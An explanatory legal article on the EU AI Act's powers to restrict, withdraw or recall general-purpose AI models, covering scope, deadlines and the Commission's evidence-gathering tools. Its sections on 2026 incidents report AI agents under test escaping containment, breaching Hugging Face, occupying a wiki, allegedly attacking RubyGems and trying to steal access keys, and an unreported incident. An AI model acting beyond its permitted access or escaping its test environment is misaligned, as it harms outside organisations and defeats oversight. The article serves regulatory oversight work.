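# How the EU can restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models without a licensing system

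## How product-safety law works without a licence

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 regulation that sets common rules for artificial intelligence in all member states. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that power chatbots, coding assistants and a growing number of other products. A company may release such a model in the EU without anyone's approval. Since 2 August 2026, however, *Article 93* has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to ask the company to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. By early December 2026, no request to withdraw or recall a model had become public.

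The terms "withdraw" and "recall" come from older EU rules on toys, kettles and machinery. So does the broader idea that a company sells a product first and an authority steps in later if something is wrong with it.

### Selling first, answering later

A company that makes electric kettles works out which EU rules cover them, checks the design against those rules, records the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters "CE" on the product. Nobody in government has looked at the kettle yet. No central EU body issues the mark or permission to use it, according to the European Union's guide *CE marking*. The manufacturer puts it on and is responsible for the whole product, including parts that other firms supplied. The kettle can then go on sale in every member state. A national authority may check it afterwards and ask for the file, which the manufacturer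 must keep for at least ten years.

EU lawyers call the checking stage *conformity assessment*, and for many products the manufacturer does it alone. For some riskier ones, such as medical devices and certain machinery, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. According to the European Union's page *Conformity assessment*, this step comes before the product reaches the market. EU product law therefore requires outside approval before sale for some products, but general-purpose AI models are not among them.

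Most of this system dates from 2008, when the EU adopted a package called the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that the package's main decision contains standard provisions that lawmakers apply to each product law, so that the separate laws stay consistent. The AI Act, for example, takes its definition of a distributor almost word for word from *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), replacing "manufacturer" with "provider" and "product" with "AI system".

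Under a licensing system, such as the EU's for medicines, a company may not sell a product until a public authority has authorised it. If officials have doubts before release, they can withhold authorisation until the company persuades them. If doubts arise later, they can stop sales by suspending or revoking the authorisation. Under ordinary product-safety law, there is no authorisation to suspend. The product is already lawfully on sale, so the authority has to find out what is wrong, show that the problem justifies acting, and then get the company to stop selling it.

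Letting companies sell products without prior approval works only as well as the checks that follow, and for ordinary goods the record is not encouraging. Ashton reports checks on 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or roughly 46,000 across the EU, and the Commission itself has called market surveillance "insufficient". In spring 2025, authorities checked toys and small electronics on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests put the share of dangerous products at 84%. The authorities had chosen those goods because they expected problems, so the figures do not represent products in general. Advanced AI models pose a different problem. Few companies make them, so an authority could in principle look at every one, but examining even one well is hard.

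The framework also fits AI models awkwardly because it concentrates, as Ashton notes, on the moment when a product first goes on the market. The CE mark applies to the product only as it was at that moment. This works for a kettle, which stays much the same for years, but a company can keep training an AI model or change its safeguards long after release.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

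The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. An *AI system* is the working product. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law) to explain that models are essential components of systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models.

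According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations in training, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, to help identify general-purpose models. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

The Act also assigns roles to the companies involved. For example, a bank in Madrid might sort job applications with a hiring tool that a software firm in Munich built on a model from a laboratory in California. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, the laboratory is the *provider* of the model because it developed the model (or had someone develop it) and put it on the market under its own name. The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and it is also a *downstream provider* because the tool incorporates a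 model. The bank is the *deployer* because it uses the tool under its own authority. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer.

The hiring tool is a *high-risk AI system*. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as sensitive, as it does with recruitment, or if it is a safety component of a product that already has its own EU safety law. Most systems meet neither condition. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

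Two terms determine when duties begin. *Making available on the market* means supplying a model or system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This applies even if the supply is free, as when a company gives away its chatbot. *Placing on the market* means making the model or system available in the EU for the first time.

Suppose the kettles overheat. In a *withdrawal*, the maker stops deliveries and shops clear their shelves, but customers keep the kettles they already have. In a *recall*, the maker asks customers to send their kettles back. Article 3 defines both terms for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling one means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Commission's third option, *restriction*, has no definition, but in its ordinary sense it means a limit on how,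 to whom or with which functions a company supplies the model in the EU.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole text, shows that the EU left both definitions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The natural reading is to apply them to models by analogy. This is easy enough for withdrawal but harder for recall, because a customer who returns a file, unlike one who returns a physical product, may well have kept a copy.

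### How models came into the Act

The gap arose because the Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, dealt with AI systems and sorted them by use. It banned some uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and imposed nothing on the rest. A model that can screen job applicants, write poems and debug software has no single use to sort it by. Member states began adding provisions on general-purpose AI during 2022. After ChatGPT came out that November, general-purpose AI became one of the main disputes in the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 with a separate chapter on models.

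The late addition of general-purpose models is still visible in the AI Act's definitions. Those for a general-purpose model, systemic risk and a downstream provider come at the end of the list of 68, while "importer", "distributor", "conformity assessment" and "CE marking" still refer only to AI systems.

The provider of a high-risk AI system goes through much the same sequence as a kettle maker: an assessment, a declaration and a mark. The provider of a general-purpose AI model does not have to take any of these steps. Its duties apply once it places the model on the market, according to the recital at artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Commission may later ask whether it has met them. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission that they are developing one, but they do not have to wait for an answer.

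The duties come in two layers. All providers of general-purpose models have those in *Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text. They must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it over when the authorities ask;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
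- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

The second layer applies only to models with *systemic risk*. This is a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

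A model can enter this class in two ways under *Article 51*, again in the European Commission's text. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for counting as a general-purpose model, but a provider can contest the presumption. The second is for the Commission to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. This route was needed because computing power, though easy to measure, is only a rough guide to what a model can do. When designating a model, the Commission can consider test results, the number of users and the tools the model has access to, according to its questions and answers on models. It can also change the computing threshold as technology develops.

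Providers in this class have further duties under Article 55, whose text the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it do harm), and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

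Duties in such general terms leave a provider wondering how much testing is enough. The *Code of Practice* is meant to help with that. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until a formal European technical standard exists; one that does not has to show the Commission some other adequate means. The duties bind both of them equally. Most of the companies making the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's note on its enforcement powers. (A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories and concerns a separate part of the Act.)

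Under *Article 88* (Mishcon de Reya's copy), only the Commission supervises and enforces the rules on models, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, national market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale, handle most AI systems, but the AI Office handles those that come from the same provider as the underlying model.

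### The timetable

The Act's rules take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with one addition for older models from an August 2026 client alert by the law firm WSGR.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular AI practices apply |
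| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The July 2026 amendments (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, or the AI Omnibus) set the last two dates, postponing high-risk duties that had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. They did not change the date for enforcing the model rules. The model chapter, which negotiators added late, is therefore enforceable now, while the high-risk rules at the centre of the original draft will not apply for at least another year. National authorities can already enforce the bans and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes.

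From August 2025 to August 2026, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. During that time, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. It intends to keep trying these dialogues first and to use its formal powers when they are not enough. A Commission official likewise spoke of "constructive dialogue" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A request to withdraw a model is therefore likely to come late in a case, after much correspondence.

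### The official's task

An official who suspects that a model should not stay on the EU market has this work to do, roughly in this order:

1. Establish that the Act reaches the model, given when and how the provider released it.
2. Gather evidence, through requests for information, outside alerts and tests of the model itself.
3. Choose a measure, from a promise to fix the problem up to a recall, and put the request to the provider.
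4. Enforce it if the provider refuses or delays, with urgent orders or fines that will stand up in court.
5. Work out whether a national authority should act against a high-risk system that uses the model.
6. See that the measure takes effect on the copies people already have.

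## Which models the Commission can reach: unreleased, new and older ones

Before the Commission asks a company to withdraw a model, it has to show that the AI Act covers that model. It must establish that the model is general-purpose, that the company is its provider, and that the company has placed it on the EU market. This is obvious for a chatbot that anyone in the EU can open in a browser, but harder to establish if the developer sells the model only in America, another company has retrained it, it came out before the rules began, or it has not been released.

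The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain most of the detail. They do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently may have to defend its reading in court.

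### The basic test

The training threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations is a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with ten times that much computation. A model below the threshold still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. These exceptions are unlikely to cause disputes about the models behind the leading chatbots.

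The provider is usually easy to identify too. A developer that uploads its model to another company's hosting site remains the provider. When a consortium has a model built, the European Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case.

Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Before doing so, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which gives officials a local contact. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement.

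The Commission lists many ways to place a model on the market, including a download, a cloud service, a mobile app, a chatbot on a website, a copy on a customer's own servers and an application programming interface (a connection through which other software uses the model). It also considers a model with no outside customers to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

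### Models withheld from the EU

A developer can avoid EU rules by launching its model only outside the EU. The Commission has no power over a model that nobody supplies in the EU, but this is hard to ensure because other companies may build the model into products they supply there.

Suppose a developer in Texas supplies a model to a software firm in Canada, which builds it into a design tool and sells the tool in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model is on the EU market as soon as the tool is, and the Texan developer is its provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other firms' systems. If the Canadian firm still sells the tool in France, that firm becomes the model's provider.

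This rule ensures that somebody is always answerable, but they may be able to do very little. The Canadian firm can stop selling the tool in France, but it may have no records of how the Texan developer trained the model and no way to change it, for example to remove a dangerous capability. In a case like this, the Commission would probably get further by asking for a withdrawal than a repair.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

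Many companies take an existing model and train it further for their own purposes. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the new version only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The Commission's general FAQ gives the same figure.

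For example, if the original developer used 6 × 10^25 operations, a modifier becomes a provider once it uses more than 2 × 10^25. Often the modifier will not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission then sets the limit at a third of the Act's threshold for such risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is one-sixth of the limit in the example. For other models, it uses a third of the general-purpose threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

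A modifier that becomes a provider is normally responsible only for what it changed. For instance, it documents the training data it added, and the original developer documents the rest. But if the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment and security.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. A more serious weakness is that computation is a poor measure of danger, since someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The guidelines leave some room to cover such a case, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test mentions systemic risk. But the FAQ says that companies that modify a model become providers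 only in exceptional circumstances, which it defines by the one-third figure. Pursuing a modifier far below that figure would therefore go against expectations that the Commission itself had created.

The rule also applies only to companies other than the original provider. When that provider trains its model further, or has someone do so on its behalf, the Commission regards the result as the same model. This has a large effect on older models.

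### Models from before August 2025

Under Article 111(3), providers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even after that date, the Commission will not expect them to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" data if that is impossible or disproportionately hard, though they must disclose and justify where they fall short.

Nobody has yet tested whether the Commission can request the withdrawal of such a model before August 2027. A provider's best argument against a request would rest on Article 88, which gives the Commission power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, the part of the Act that contains the model duties. The provider could argue that the Commission has nothing to enforce until those duties are due, and that a withdrawal request would deprive it of the two years legislators deliberately gave it to comply.

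The opposing argument rests on the wording of the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. Article 111(3) postpones a deadline for *providers*. It does not mention the Commission's powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026 with no exception for older models. By contrast, the preceding paragraph applies the Act to operators of older high-risk systems "only if" the system's design changes significantly. Legislators could have used the same wording if they had wanted to exempt older models completely. Article 93 also allows the Commission to request a restriction, withdrawal or recall where "necessary and appropriate", without requiring a breach of duty, and Article 101 lists failure to comply with such a request as a separate ground for a fine.

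The Commission probably already has the power, but could use it only in a few cases. Missing documentation or a missing copyright policy could not justify a withdrawal, because the provider is not yet required to have them. The Commission would need evidence of a serious risk from the model itself and a reason it could not wait. A court might still prefer the argument from Article 88.

Three examples show how the dates work, as of December 2026:

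- A company released a model in the EU in March 2025 and has not changed it since. Its duties fall due on 2 August 2027. A withdrawal request today would have to rest on a serious risk.
- A company launched a model in the United States in February 2025 and in the EU on 15 September 2025. Only the EU date counts, so the model is not an older one. The company has had duties since that September, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
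- A company released a model in the EU in June 2025, trained it further and brought out a much better version in October 2026. On the Commission's view this is still the same model, so the new version appears to keep the 2027 deadline. Had another company done the further training, using more than a third of the original computation, it would have had a new model and immediate duties.

The third result is odd because a provider can add powerful new abilities to an old base model and keep its extra time, while a competitor doing the same work cannot. The Commission might want to argue that a sufficiently changed model is a new one, but its own guidelines would make that difficult. They deliberately define a "model" broadly and trace it back to its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. The problem will disappear in August 2027.

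### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, three companies reported that models under test had reached outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares also mentions an incident in May involving OpenAI's models and RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language.

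Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. That October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the Act's research exemption places testing outside its scope. By then, the Commission had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

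On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. They also said that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Evidence that they did could help the Commission show a risk to the EU, but it would not settle jurisdiction. Whether the Act covers a general-purpose model depends on whether someone has placed it on the EU market, not on where the victims of an accident are.

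### Why the Act might not apply

The lawyers have a strong case, starting with the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. All the duties in Chapter V fall on providers of general-purpose models, so if a model under test does not legally count as one, those duties cannot apply to it.

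Article 2(8) supports the same reading, because it excludes from the Act any research, testing or development activity on a model before it goes on the market. Recital 97 also supports it, stating that the obligations for models should apply once the models are on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. On this view, a developer whose unreleased model causes harm could be liable under other laws, but not under the Act's rules for models on the market. Article 2(8) itself requires testing to comply with other EU law.

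The Commission would be unwise to argue that these tests fall outside the protection of Article 2(8) because they ended up affecting real organisations. Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as the temporary testing of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A model that gets out of a test by accident does not fit this description well.

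The other research exemption, in Article 2(6), is less useful to the companies. It covers a model or system only if scientific research and development is the sole purpose for which someone built it and put it into service. Pistillo (2025) reads this narrowly in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on models that companies use only internally. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the resulting model or system goes on the market or into service.

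The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work aimed at developing a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a model that helps a company improve its products. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific but not small, and EU data protection law counts even applied and privately funded research as scientific. But a company's flagship model has commercial purposes on any definition, so it is hard to see how science could be its *sole* purpose.

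### Why it might

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. It can cite recital 114, which says providers should take measures along the model's entire lifecycle. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the law's articles, as Pistillo notes in discussing another part of the Act. Recital 114 alone therefore cannot bring testing under the Act if Article 2(8) excludes it.

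Article 52(1) is much better support, since it is part of the binding text. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. Because companies plan their use of computing power long in advance, the Commission tells them to estimate it before the large pre-training run starts. The duty therefore applies to models that have not been released. If Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose model excluded everything before release, this part of Article 52 would be pointless, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless. The lawyers can reply that one special notification rule does not prove that all the other duties also apply before release.

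The purpose of the duties also supports applying them before release, since a company that began its Article 55 risk assessments on launch day would be too late to prevent much harm. The Commission already seems to reason this way about accidents in testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about the May incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice. Signatories commit to assessing risks along the whole lifecycle and to continuing with *development* only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. A voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that it does not cover, but a signatory would be in an awkward position if it argued that safety during development is outside the Commission's remit.

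Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act for the European Parliament, believes that the Commission has the powers it needs and lacks only political backing, resources and expertise. He told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, test them independently, require companies to reduce risks and "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". His opinion is good evidence of what at least some legislators wanted. But he mentions restricting or recalling only models that are already on the market, so he and the lawyers may not disagree on this point.

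### Models that companies use themselves

Some models are neither being tested nor on sale. A company may finish a model and let its own staff use it for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before launching it in 2023. According to a report by the evaluator METR, cited by Pistillo, the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

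Pistillo considers two ways in which the Act could cover such a model. One is to read "placing on the market" so broadly that it includes supplying a model to one's own business. He doubts that the words naturally mean this. This reading would also nearly erase the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", a separate term in the Act that includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU.

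He finds the other way more persuasive. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. This would cover most internal use, because a model is rarely much use to staff until the company makes it part of a system by adding an interface and tools. It would also avoid the strange result of the Act applying to a company's weaker internal systems but not to those based on its most powerful models.

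One limit is that the same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meeting notes would presumably be exempt, but one that runs a bank's customer service would not. A model that helps to write the code for the next one could be exempt or not, because the work is internal but the company may have no new product without it. The other limit is geographical. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU, so a model used only by a laboratory's staff in California may not qualify. Pistillo suggests that access for employees in a European office could be enough, though he acknowledges that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear.

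### What the text supports

Whether the duties apply depends largely on which model was tested. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If the tested version came from the same run as a model already on the EU market, the duties apply to what the company does with that version in the laboratory. Article 2(8) would not exempt this work, because it covers only testing before a model goes on the market. A court might not accept such a broad definition of a model, but if it did, this argument would be the Commission's best way to reach the incidents.

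The position is different for a model from a new pre-training run. If the company later releases such a model in the EU, it must be able to show that it has properly assessed the model's risks. The Commission could reasonably ask what happened during testing, and a serious accident that was never investigated would count against the company. If the company never releases the model and does not use it internally in any of the ways that count, the lawyers are right, because it is hard to find anything in the Act that applies apart from the duty to notify.

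OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, just before the Commission could enforce the duties. The European Commission's guidelines announce fines for providers that are not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A provider that had fixed its problems by then could argue that the fines do not apply to it.

Even if a company has a duty to manage a model's risks before release, the Commission cannot withdraw or recall the model before it is supplied, because there is no supply to stop and there are no copies to bring back. Only "restriction" might apply before release, since the Commission could try asking a company not to launch a model. But this would amount to refusing a permission that the Act does not require. Legislators chose not to create a licence for models, so they are unlikely to have created one unintentionally in Article 93.

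If a tested version belongs to a model already on sale, the Commission could ask the provider to improve its containment, and could in principle restrict the version that customers use. It would have to explain why an accident in a laboratory makes that version dangerous, which may be difficult if the public version has safeguards that the tested one lacked. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also respond that it has shut the model down and is using a different one. Under the Commission's definition, that response works only if the replacement comes from a different pre-training run.

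## Gathering evidence: information requests, alerts and model evaluations

Because model providers do not have to present their evidence before release, the Commission has to seek it out. Providers can usually keep their technical documentation to themselves until an authority asks for it, so an official who suspects that a model is dangerous may have little initial information beyond a news story.

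Under the AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, and downstream companies and a panel of experts can raise concerns. The Commission can then demand documents and, if these are not enough, test the model.

### Serious-incident reports

Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to advise against reporting.

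The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Companies have complained that these terms are vague. For advanced models, the larger problem is that the list covers only harms that have already happened. A model that escapes its test environment but damages nothing has arguably not caused a serious incident, even though officials would want to know about it.

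The Code of Practice gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But neither category clearly covers a model that misbehaves without measurable consequences, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) likewise conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that providers may not have to report future incidents, although OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch is on the expert panel that advises the AI Office.

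OpenAI did report that breach. It said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, so it could have tried arguing that the Act did not apply. It has been less forthcoming about less dramatic incidents.

### The incident that OpenAI did not report

On 12 May 2026, a member of the RubyGems security team said publicly that the service was under a major attack. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have known where the attack came from until September, when three independent researchers traced it to the company's AI agents.

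Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, summarises the evidence. Many of the uploaded software packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The packages also fetched the same sort of files as agents that had taken over a disused German wiki, and used similar tricks. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already admitted that the wiki agents were its own.

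OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were doing harmless tasks and gathering public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Whether OpenAI had to file a report is open to dispute. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of the rules, but acknowledges that the Act does not make the required level of severity entirely clear. OpenAI could argue that a four-day freeze on new accounts is reversible and that nobody has shown serious harm to property. The Commission could point to the clean-up and to the alleged attempts to steal access keys, though it is unclear whether these succeeded.

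Willison sees two possible explanations for why OpenAI did not tell RubyGems about the attack. Either the company could not find it in its own logs, even after later incidents gave it reason to look, or it knew and chose not to tell the victim. An official should try to establish which is true, because the Act requires providers both to keep track of serious incidents and to report them. The remedy for the first is better record-keeping, while the second would give the Commission reason to doubt whatever else the company has told it.

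News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. In early September, The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The first account is probably better evidence because it cites a named official. Even if OpenAI did file a report, it may have come too late to meet the "undue delay" standard, because the agents had occupied the wiki in the spring.

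An official could have noticed the RubyGems attack in May, since the victim had announced it. Very few companies can run large numbers of capable agents, so the AI Office could have sent each of them the public notice and asked whether its systems were involved. The companies could have declined to answer at that time, but since August the Commission has been able to require an answer.

### Complaints and expert alerts

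Under Article 89, a downstream provider can complain to the AI Office that a model provider has infringed the Act. The complaint must describe the facts, name the relevant provisions and explain why the downstream provider thinks the model provider has broken them. The Munich software firm from the earlier example could complain if the Californian laboratory refused to explain the limits of the model behind the firm's hiring tool.

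Downstream firms use a model every day and may be the first to notice when its behaviour changes, but they depend on their supplier, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure for investigating model providers, requires the Commission to let a complainant comment before it closes proceedings that it opened after a complaint. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

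The AI Office has also opened a general complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The whistleblower channel may prove more valuable for incidents during testing, because downstream firms never see unreleased models.

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, it can issue a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority and must set out the facts and the reasons for concern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission may respond by requesting information, testing the model, asking for measures or designating the model as having systemic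 risk.

The panel can seek information from a provider without issuing an alert. If at least a third of its members (20 of 60) agree, it can ask the Commission to request the information on its behalf. The Commission may do so if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate.

On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and how well people can still monitor models. Such a meeting can inform the Commission but does not have the legal effect of an alert.

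### Information requests

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It can do so without an incident, complaint or alert. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the provider.

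A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. A provider that wants more time must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

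This power could help with the dispute over unreleased models, because only the developer has the records that would show whether a tested model came from the same pre-training run as one already on the EU market. If a company has a model on that market, the Commission can say it needs to know how the two are related to assess whether the company is complying. The company might refuse to answer by arguing that the Act does not cover testing, but it would then be assuming that the tested model is separate from the marketed one, which is what the Commission is trying to find out.

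Article 91 applies only to model providers, so the Commission cannot use it to demand records from a victim such as RubyGems or from a cloud company that hosts a model, though victims will often cooperate voluntarily. It also does not allow officials to search a company's offices, so they largely depend on the provider to find and produce the right documents.

### What the Commission has asked so far

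The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". But the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

The figure of more than 30 companies, which some reports give for these requests, is the number that the Commission asked about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Those companies had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

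The questions about safety went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them. She told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. A developer that received no request may have satisfied the AI Office or may already have been talking to it.

The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

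OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's incidents. According to Constantin, Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

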